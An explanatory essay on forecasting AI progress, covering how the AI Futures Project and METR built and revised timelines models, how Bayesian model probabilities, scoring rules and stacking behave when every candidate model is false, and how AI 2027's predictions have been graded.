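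Agreement between the methods doesn't test an assumption that several of them share. ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is choosing ideas that work in small experiments and will also work at full scale, which AI can practise because researchers can measure the outcome. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to measure. In the original model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. *AI Takeoff* keeps this rate for the first skill and reduces it to half a standard deviation for the second. In the adapted model, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve at the original rate. Changing one shared assumption moves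 the date by 20 months, more than the whole spread of the simple extrapolations.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a related objection to extending Anthropic's automation graph. He argues that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process, and that neither necessarily means faster progress. Even once AI does every task that people can specify, people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. The top level of automation on the graph was still at 0%, so anyone who wants a date for it has to infer one from the levels below.

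Other forecasters' reactions to the METR report don't add much independent support either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She worked from the same report and thanked Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought many people were catching up on evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier. He had read the same report and forecasts when he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

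### From one anchor to three

In August, the AI Futures Project had already tried to make its forecasts more robust. One input to its model is the effective compute at which an "automated coder" becomes possible, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The project had set this input using time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternative methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on the revenue of the leading AI company. To their surprise, the three methods gave similar dates, which they called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness.

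The simplest version of the coding method assumes that the speedup beyond 1 grows exponentially. If u is the speedup today, A is the speedup at which the automated coder arrives and d is the doubling time, the wait is

T = d · log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a speedup of 2 today, a speedup of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months, which put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. But estimates of today's speedup varied widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's internal survey from April 2026 gave 4. If 1.04 is right, the automated coder arrives in about 44 months, in spring 2030. If 4 is right, and the doubling time is 3.5 months, based on the survey trend, it arrives in May 2027. One method can therefore give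 dates three years apart, and whether it agrees with the other two depends on which values the forecaster picks.

Kokotajlo wrote that all three methods had given basically the same answer "independently", and that he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head, which gives some protection against tuning. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may still have leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple coding model before choosing his own values for the coding method. The same three people chose the inputs for every method. Their final median dates for the automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, so the result depended heavily on the forecaster even though all three used the same model.

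The data overlapped as well. The survey behind the coding trend and the revenue figures the forecasters used to judge revenue growth both came from Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that the survey was nearly the only direct public evidence of acceleration, and that almost nobody outside Anthropic knew how carefully the company had done it. Time horizons are more independent, since METR measures them on models from several companies.

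Even so, the new methods made the forecast less dependent on the disputed superexponential curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect the coding speedup to grow somewhat faster than exponentially too, but this affects the date much less. They are also less uncertain about the speedup an automated coder would bring than about the horizon it would need. Getting a similar date this way is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the forecast depends entirely on the superexponential curve.

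The agreement does less to answer doubts about the rest of the model. All three methods help to set the same figure, which the model then converts into a date using the same assumptions about future computing power and automated research. Agreement between the methods couldn't reveal an error in those assumptions, and it gave no sign of the acceleration that METR reported less than three months later.

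### The same model with 8 parameters instead of 33

Another way to test a complicated model is to remove most of its parts. Thomas Kwa of METR, the lead author of its time-horizon paper, did this to the AI Futures Model in February 2026, in about 15 hours of work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his version, which has 8 parameters instead of 33. The simplified model leaves out time horizons and the separate treatment of research taste, and in it AI never quite automates all of AI research.

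If f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, people do the remaining 1 − f, and the model assumes that they are the bottleneck. Spreading the same people over fewer tasks multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f), so automating half the tasks doubles it and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f = σ(v · (ln(CS) − ln E))

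C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to take AI from 50% of tasks to 73%.

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (the post gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another). Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", and that any reasonable model would predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

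The two models agree on the broad picture but not on the date. METR describes the full model's fast timelines as reaching superintelligence by about mid-2031, before the simple model has automated 99% of AI research. The gap is unsurprising because Kwa deliberately made most of his simplifications conservative, although he also let computing power substitute for labour more easily, which makes progress faster. Removing time horizons also removed the full model's most troublesome parameter, which sets how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier. By Kwa's account, changing that parameter could move the full model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

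So the prospect of very powerful AI in the 2030s doesn't depend on superexponential time horizons, full automation or superhuman research taste. But Kwa's forecast isn't independent, because he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around.

A still simpler calculation shows what does most of the work in his version. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026 and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Suppose that it keeps growing at exactly that rate, with no extra speedup from automation and no slowdown in computing power, and that AI could already do 37.5% of the tasks, the middle of Kwa's range. The time to reach 99% is

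T = (ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.375/0.625)) / (v · ln 13)

Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The middle value, 2.85, gives 5.7 years, or September 2031, roughly a year before the date from the simulation. The low value gives the end of 2028 and the high value spring 2034. A model without any feedback loop can therefore give a date close to Kwa's, but that date varies by more than five years depending on how quickly better AI turns into automated research. Kwa also found, in a sensitivity analysis, that the result depended heavily on v and on how fast software gets harder to improve.

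The same news can also affect the two models' forecasts differently. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They attributed the change to new time-horizon measurements, a faster estimated horizon trend, and a lower guess at the horizon an automated coder would need. Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons, so none of this would have changed its date unless someone had also revised its estimates of software progress or automation.

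## Should a false model be judged by its probability or by its predictions?

In the AI 2027 timelines model, Lifland gave the steady and superexponential curves a 45% chance each, though nobody expects AI progress to follow either formula exactly. If a probability measures how likely something is to be true, both should have been given zero.

Statisticians face the same puzzle because their models are usually *misspecified*, meaning no setting of the parameters reproduces the process behind the data. They still assign these models positive probabilities and update those probabilities as data come in.

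Suppose an AI agent succeeds in half of its attempts at some task. Nobody knows this, and analysts have only two models, one that puts the success rate at 40% and one that puts it at 65%. An analyst gives each model a 50% chance at the start and then watches 200 attempts, of which 100 succeed. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave to this record:

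(0.4 / 0.65)^100 × (0.6 / 0.35)^100 ≈ 210

The odds are now 210 to 1 in favor of the 40% model. Its *posterior probability*, meaning its probability after taking the data into account, is 99.5%, even though its 40% figure is still wrong by ten percentage points.

### What is the 99.5% a probability of?

Bayesians of every school take the probability of a hypothesis to be the probability that it is true, so the axioms require them to give any model they know to be false a probability of zero. An analyst who did this would learn nothing from new evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability, and zero times anything is zero. Yet researchers do give positive probabilities to models they know to be false. Linguists, for example, give them to family trees on which languages split instantly and never influence each other again. The philosopher Olav Vassend calls this conflict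 the interpretive problem.

Some false assumptions still leave a model's probabilities meaningful. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, considers someone who weighs an object on a scale and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a perfect bell curve. The object still has a real mass, so "there is a 50% chance that it weighs 2 kg" makes sense, though the figure may be off. But if someone fits a straight line to a relationship that isn't straight, the slope of that line doesn't correspond to any quantity in the world. AI forecasts contain both kinds of number. A chip has a real price even if the model that uses it is crude. On the AI 2027 curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and that 10% has no true value to match unless horizons really follow the curve.

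Giving the probability to a different statement, such as "40% is the best of the candidate rates", doesn't solve the problem. That statement can be true, but it doesn't imply how likely the next success is, so the analyst has no likelihood to put into Bayes' theorem. In 2013 Richard Morey and two colleagues suggested using odds instead of probabilities because, they argued, models are neither true nor false. Vassend replies that it's just as unclear what 5-to-1 odds on such a model would mean.

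Vassend thinks the only solution is to reinterpret probability itself, and he discusses two ways to do it. Jan Sprenger, another philosopher, proposed a counterfactual reading, on which a model's probability is how likely it would be to be true if one of the candidate models were true. Vassend instead proposes that it is the probability that the model is the closest to the truth among the candidates. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) argues that anyone who spells out Sprenger's reading has to decide which imaginary world is most like ours, and that this amounts to deciding which model is closest to the truth.

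Either way, the probability depends on the analyst's goals, because closeness to the truth can be measured in many ways. Vassend's example is a set of straight lines that relate air pressure to wind speed in storms, when the true relationship is a curve. An engineer designing a building to withstand storms wants the line whose worst error is smallest, and can rule out very steep lines in advance. Someone who only needed a line that is exactly right for at least one pressure would favour the steep ones, since they are more likely to cross the curve somewhere. Bayesians usually advise keeping beliefs and goals separate, but Vassend argues that this is impossible when all the candidates are false.

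Under the closest-to-the-truth reading, the 99.5% has a meaning but seems far too high. By the measure of closeness built into Bayes' theorem (explained below), the 40% model is closer if the true rate is under 52.6%. Suppose the analyst began by considering every true rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 100 successes in 200 attempts, the probability that the true rate is under 52.6% is only about 77%. The two-model calculation gives 99.5% because it treats 40% and 65% as the only possible rates. Vassend notes that the new readings may sometimes justify other ways of measuring evidence and updating on it, because the standard arguments for Bayes' rule assume the standard meaning of probability.

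### Checking a model instead of believing it

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, reject the idea that scientists learn by tracking the probabilities of rival models. They write that they have never seen a social science model that came close to including everything that matters. They therefore treat the prior, the probabilities an analyst starts with, as an assumption that can be tested like any other, rather than as a record of anyone's beliefs. The prior keeps estimates from swinging too much with the data.

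Their main tool is the *posterior predictive check*, which asks whether a fitted model can produce data that look like the real data:

1. Fit the model, which gives a range of plausible values for its parameters.
2. Draw one set of values from that range and simulate a data set as large as the real one.
3. Calculate some summary T of the simulated data, such as the number of successes.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and see where the real T falls among the simulated ones.

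Analysts can plot the comparison, which Gelman and Shalizi prefer, or reduce it to a number:

p = Pr(T(simulated data) > T(real data))

A value very close to 0 means the model would hardly ever produce a T as high as the real one. The 40% model has no parameters to fit, so an analyst can start simulating immediately. In 200 attempts it produces 80 successes on average, and 100 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The 65% model averages 130 and almost never produces as few as 100. Both models fail badly, even though the 40% model has a posterior probability of 99.5%. The posterior odds compared the two models only with each other.

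The choice of T determines which flaws a check can detect. Suppose the agent succeeded in 30 of its first 100 attempts and 70 of its second 100, because its developers updated it halfway. A model with one constant, unknown success rate easily reproduces the total of 100 successes, so a check on the total finds nothing wrong. But a check on the difference between the two halves detects the flaw, since the real difference is 40 and about 95% of the simulated differences are no bigger than 14. The analyst learns that the model is wrong and that letting the rate change over time would improve it.

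Gelman and Shalizi's first model of American survey data gave each state its own overall lean but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. When they graphed the fitted model against the data, they saw that the effect of income differed between states. They let the effect vary in the model and found that rich and poor voters differed far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

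They also dislike splitting belief between two models, such as by putting 40% on one and 60% on the other. They would rather build a larger model that includes both as special cases. For the AI agent, that could mean allowing any success rate between 0 and 1.

Vassend calls their refusal to interpret the probabilities "an admission of defeat". That seems harsh, since people can use a fitted model without deciding what its probability means. The practical objections are stronger. Passing a check means little if the check would probably have missed the error, and statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough. Checks also provide no way to combine two models that both fail, which a forecaster who has to publish a date needs to do.

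### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Friedman wanted economists to judge theories by their predictions, and a *scoring rule* makes that judgement exact. It is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), these rules began in meteorology. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the two most common rules are:

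Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower Brier scores are better. Logarithmic scores are never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. An 80% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are −0.22 and −1.61, respectively.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. For somebody who believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is

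q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if p equals q. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules fail to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a contest penalizes forecasters by adding up the distances between forecast and outcome. Somebody who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the contest rewards exaggeration. Another common rule counts how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this rule is proper but not *strictly* proper. No other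 forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but a forecaster who believes 51% does just as well by reporting 99%.

Even two strictly proper scoring rules can disagree about which false model is better. Suppose a type of accident happens in 1% of deployments, and one model puts the rate at 0.1% while another puts it at 2.5%. The 0.1% model gets the better Brier score on average because its estimate is closer to the true rate. The 2.5% model gets the better logarithmic score on average because the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens. Vassend's point about goals applies here too, since someone preparing for accidents probably has more reason to use the logarithmic rule.

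That rule can mislead when forecasts cover a continuous quantity, such as a date. *Holes in Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Yao, 2020) gives the example of a test kit that reads 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. The true model has an average logarithmic score of −0.33, but a bell curve centred on 0, which is plainly wrong, scores better at −0.27. It does so only because its score uses a density (probability per unit of measurement) instead of a probability. Likewise, a forecaster who gives a density per year for the arrival of some AI system will outscore one who gives the same forecast as a density per month, unless someone converts the units first.

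### Posterior odds are already a record of predictions

It might seem that scoring rules offer an alternative to Bayesian probabilities, but posterior odds are themselves based on scores. They depend on each model's *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model gave to all the data before seeing any of it. That probability can be split into a chain of forecasts, each using only the earlier observations:

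ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the logarithmic score of a one-step-ahead forecast. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces this use of the formula at least to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984.

For example, the larger model allows any success rate and initially treats all rates as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, its probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the agent succeeds twice and then fails, the probabilities of those outcomes are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. If the failure comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which also multiply to 1/12. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the logarithmic score is the only one whose running total never depends on the order of the data.

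So the odds of 210 to 1 already measured how well the models predicted. But they give every forecast equal weight, including those a model makes before it has any data. After 50 attempts with 25 successes, the odds favor the 40% model over the flexible model by about 2 to 1, even though only the flexible model allows for the true rate. The flexible model fell behind early, when it had little data for estimating the rate. After 200 attempts with 100 successes, the odds favor the flexible model by about 5 to 1.

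Fong and Holmes give an example in which changing the prior reverses which model the data favour. They generated 100 data points from a sloping straight line plus noise, and compared a flat line, a straight line and a parabola. When the prior kept the slope close to zero, the straight line beat the flat one by about 26 to 1. When they made the prior extremely vague, the same data favoured the flat line by about 7 to 1. A vague prior spreads probability over enormous slopes, so the model's first few forecasts are terrible. Fong and Holmes suggest using the first part of the data only for fitting and scoring the forecasts after that. When they set aside a tenth of the data in this way, the straight line won under every prior they tried.

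Gelman and Yao give the rule of thumb that if a slope is really around 1, widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 1,000 hardly changes the estimated slope but divides the odds for the model that includes it by about 100. This is a problem for comparing timelines models by their posterior odds, because the modelers chose many of the ranges by intuition.

### How the closest model wins

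The measure of closeness behind all this is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For an event with true probability q and a model that puts it at p, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With a true rate of 0.5, D is about 0.020 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for the 40% model and 0.047 nats for the 65% model. The divergence is also the average logarithmic score a forecaster loses per observation by using the model instead of the truth. The gap between two models' divergences therefore equals the gap between their expected logarithmic scores, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) note in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Here the gap is about 0.027 nats per attempt, which adds up to 5.35 over 200 attempts, and e^5.35 is about 210.

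Those odds assume that the results come out exactly as expected. With 93 successes instead of 100, the odds in favour of the 40% model rise to about 270,000 to 1. With 107, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the 65% model. The evidence would favour the worse model in roughly one out of five runs of 200 attempts, but in only about 1% of runs of 2,000 attempts, where the expected odds have more than twenty digits.

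More data don't help if the two models are equally far from the truth. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the models put it at 40% and 60%. Neither is more accurate, but 107 successes in 200 attempts would give odds of about 290 to 1 for the 60% model. As the data accumulate, the odds can keep switching between the models forever, and they will usually favor one of them heavily. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model often gets nearly all the probability even though other measures of fit show little difference.

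### Mixing false models

Statisticians distinguish three settings, and the right way to combine models depends on the setting. In an *M-closed* setting, one of the candidate models is true, although nobody knows which. In an *M-complete* setting, the analyst can describe a better model than any of the candidates but uses the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain. AI forecasting is an *M-open* setting, in which the analyst knows that none of the candidates is true and can't write down the true model.

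*Bayesian model averaging* weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability. It suits the M-closed case, where one of the models is true and the weights measure the chance that each is the true one. In an M-open case, where none of them is true, it ends up putting all its weight on the closest model. After 100 successes in 200 attempts, averaging the models that predict success rates of 40% and 65% gives a forecast of 40.1%. More data push the forecast towards 40%, even though the agent keeps succeeding half the time.

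The alternative is to choose the weights for the quality of the combined forecast. If w is the weight on the 40% model, the combination gives

0.4w + 0.65(1 − w)

and with w = 0.6 this is exactly 0.5. The average logarithmic score per attempt is then −0.693, compared with −0.714 for the 40% model and −0.740 for the 65% model. Over the 200 attempts, the mixture gives the results about 59 times as much probability as the 40% model does. Neither weight is the probability of anything being true.

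This method is called *stacking*. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole probability distributions. To avoid rewarding a model for data it has already seen, they use *cross-validation*, which means hiding some of the data, fitting the models to the rest and scoring their forecasts of the hidden part. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst hides each observation in turn and chooses the weights that maximise

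(1/n) · Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, model k) )

The 40% and 65% models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out an observation doesn't change their forecasts. With 100 successes, stacking gives them the weights above, 0.6 and 0.4. The weight on the 40% model rises to 0.74 with 93 successes and falls to 0.46 with 107. The posterior odds change much more, from 270,000 to 1 for the 40% model with 93 successes to 6 to 1 for the 65% model with 107.

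Yao and colleagues also tested stacking in a case where no mixture of the candidate models is exactly right. They drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and used eight candidate curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Model averaging converged on the curve at 3. Stacking spread the weight across curves and predicted better in all but the smallest samples, but it couldn't reproduce the true curve. For example, a 60–40 mixture of the curves at 3 and 4 has the right centre, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1.

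They then added extra copies of the curve at 4. This doesn't affect stacking, because the copies add no new possible mixtures. But in model averaging, every copy gets its own share of the prior. With the 15 observations they used, the typical odds for the curve at 3 over the curve at 4 are about 4.5 to 1, so five copies of the curve at 4 would together outweigh the better model. This is a danger for AI forecasts because many timelines models are variations on one another. If an analyst averages over three descendants of the AI Futures Model and one independent model, the family gets three shares of the prior.

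In another test, Yao and colleagues included the true model on the list, which ought to favour model averaging. With enough data, stacking found the true model but model averaging did not, because the priors for the larger models penalised them. But stacking's weights are unstable with very little data, and the leave-one-out scores were unreliable when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. METR's trend had only about two observations for each parameter of the AI 2027 superexponential curve.

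When all the candidate models are false, Bayesian averaging can also do worse than settle on the closest one. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which half the points were scattered around a flat line and the other half lay exactly on it, at a single spot. The candidates were curves of up to the fiftieth degree, all of which assumed equal noise everywhere. They included the flat line, which was the best candidate by several standards. With 100 points, Bayesian averaging still produced a wiggly curve. Its logarithmic scores were fine, but it predicted new points badly as measured by squared error, which is what most people who fit a curve care about.

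Their remedy is to raise each model's likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight. In one experiment, their method set the power at about 0.4. In the AI agent example, that power would reduce odds of 210 to 1 to about 8.5 to 1. Ordinary cross-validation also had serious problems with their data, so stacking does not fix every kind of false assumption.

The M-open setting is becoming more common as AI systems start to write statistical models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) examines a method in which a language model writes many candidate models for a problem and the user averages over them. There is no reason to expect the true model to be among the candidates, so the paper replaces their posterior probabilities with stacking weights.

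### What a good score can't settle

All of these methods need outcomes, preferably many. The 40% and 65% models differ greatly by most standards, but at 0.027 nats per attempt, it takes about 112 attempts to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 between them. The superhuman coder will arrive only once, so Lifland had no series of past arrivals to score and couldn't have calculated stacking weights for his curves. His 45% was a judgement about how far to rely on each curve. Forecasters can partly get around this by also predicting more frequent events, such as benchmark results.

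That helps little with models like titotal's two curves, which nearly coincide over METR's past data and separate later. Suppose one of the curves is right and measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5. A measurement from two years before the forecast begins would provide about 0.04 nats of evidence, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 75 of them. A single measurement from two years after the forecast begins would typically favor the right curve by more than 100 to 1.

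Gelman and Yao point out that the model with the best forecasts for tomorrow need not have the best forecasts for next year. The same may be true of people. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. A large forecasting tournament in 2022 offered a partial test by asking the same people about near-term events and about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 near-term questions had answers by mid-2025, and that specialists had done about as well on them as "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records. Their near-term scores therefore give little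 reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks.

Prediction is also only one of the things people want from a model. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (Bürkner, Scholz and Radev, 2023) lists ten, including interpretability, robustness and getting causes right. Getting causes right matters most to anyone who wants to change the outcome. A model that only extends a trend in AI capabilities could predict very well for years and still be useless for estimating the effect of a limit on computing power.

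Predictive scores are least useful for comparing models of the most severe risks. If one threat model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years without a catastrophe favour the second model by only 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 330 such years to reach 20 to 1. A catastrophe in any year would immediately shift the odds by a factor of 10 towards the first model, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the estimate.

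## How well have simplified AI forecasting models predicted events?

By late 2026, some of the best-known forecasts had begun to reach their predicted dates. Bio Anchors and METR's 2025 extrapolation both seem to have predicted slower progress than occurred, but each produced little more than one distribution of dates. AI 2027 is easier to check because it makes many dated predictions about benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and politics.

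### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantity. A multiplier of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. A simple version is

m = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so m is roughly one third.

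Progress fell furthest short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real problems in software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. If the predicted rise was linear, progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted, because the score rose 2.5 points instead of 13.

The scenario's revenue prediction held up best. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure reached about $20 billion. Computing power also grew mostly at the predicted pace, though Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Most of the scenario's descriptions were accurate too. For example, it correctly predicted that in mid-2025 computer-using agents would struggle to find users while coding agents started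 to change programmers' work.

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. The mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered these figures a worse guide.

A made-up example shows how the averages can differ so much. Suppose eight benchmark predictions each have a multiplier of 0.9 and two predictions about politics each have 0.2. The mean of the ten predictions is 0.76 and their median is 0.9, but the mean of the two category means is 0.55. Averaging by category stops a large group of similar predictions from dominating the result, but it also makes the result depend on the choice of categories.

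The choice matters because the AI Futures Project also uses the multiplier to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those waits by the multiplier gives new dates:

| Multiplier | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
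| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo delayed the dates for 0.65 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

They later added that data up to July 2026 suggested a pace of about 75%. By August the project's range was 70% to 90%, but it had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Dropping a result as poor as the one for SWE-bench Verified raises the average even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

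### Why a pace multiplier is not a proper score

A proper scoring rule grades probabilities and rewards honest ones. A pace multiplier grades a single path and does neither. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some milestone is equally likely to take two years or six. If they predict t years, their expected multiplier is

½ · (t/2 + t/6) = t/3

To expect a multiplier of exactly 1, they have to predict three years, although they are certain that three years is wrong.

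Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, since multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1. The project's members have also said that the scenario was faster than their median forecasts when they published it. They should have expected a grade below 1, so 65% doesn't measure how wrong their actual beliefs were.

The AI Futures Project says the multiplier for AI's help with research is arguably unfairly harsh, because in early 2025 the forecasters overestimated how much AI was already speeding up software research at AI companies. They later lowered that figure, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. Suppose forecasters expect a speedup to go from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and then learn that it went from 1.0 to 1.2. The speedup rose by the predicted amount, but its multiplier is zero because progress is measured from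 the original estimate of 1.2.

How accurate the scenario's time-horizon forecast looks depends on which curve and which data are compared. METR's measured horizons at 80% success advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 timelines model, set to match the scenario's speed, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve displayed on the project's website. Naam instead compared the scenario with work inside AI companies and found that its horizons were 111 times longer than OpenAI's and 114 times longer than Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings.

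Pace multipliers also make errors look smaller when curves are steep. Suppose, using the two curves from the AI 2027 model, that time horizons really double every 4.5 months, but the forecast has each doubling take 10% less time than the last. After 36 months, the forecast is 9,900 hours and the real horizon is 64 hours. The forecast curve passed 64 hours in month 26, so the pace multiplier is 0.71. That may be a fair measure for someone who only wants a date, but it greatly understates the error in forecasting what AI can do in month 36.

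### The surprise of November 2026

In February, AI's help with research was one of the areas where reality was behind the AI 2027 scenario, but in November it was ahead. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was multiplying the company's pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later.

The AI Futures Project's own model had made this look very unlikely. In its latest forecasts, published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more in November 2026. In December 2025, the project had moved its dates for automated coding three to five years later, in significant part because it expected less speedup before coding was fully automated. If METR's estimate is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

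To see what the new figure implied, Lifland and colleagues filtered the model's simulations:

1. They kept the existing ranges for every parameter.
2. They ran many simulated histories, each with its own values drawn from those ranges.
3. They looked up how much AI was speeding up progress in each history in November 2026.
4. They threw away the histories that didn't match METR's estimate.
5. They looked at when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in the rest.

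The median date was February 2027, three months away. This was earlier than the dates from their simple extrapolations, partly because the surviving histories tended to start with better AI. In the median surviving history, AI's research taste had matched a median human researcher's by September 2026.

They then added a second condition, that the speedup had been 1.2 in May. This moved the date *later*, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the typical rise in the histories that met the first condition.

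A rough calculation shows why the starting point matters, assuming the part of the speedup above 1 grows exponentially. If the speedup rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, that part doubled every 3.3 months. If it rose to 1.7 from only 1.05, that part doubled every 1.6 months. If a superhuman researcher corresponds to a speedup of 10 (an invented figure), the speedup would reach that level about 12 months after November in the first case and about six months after in the second.

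### Learning from data that a model found very unlikely

Filtering simulations in this way is a brute-force form of Bayesian updating. It works well if the model is roughly right and the truth is one of its less likely histories. But of 10,000 histories drawn from Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7. The new forecast comes from those few histories, in which several parameters probably have extreme values together. The forecasters set many of the ranges by intuition, and people usually think harder about the middle of a range than about its ends.

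A surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that the model is about right, and that it gave the November figure a 4% chance. They give a 20% chance to the figure if the model is badly wrong. After seeing it, their confidence in the model should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

These numbers are invented, but any forecaster with some doubt about the model would have to make a similar adjustment. Filtering can't make that adjustment, because all the histories that remain come from the same model.

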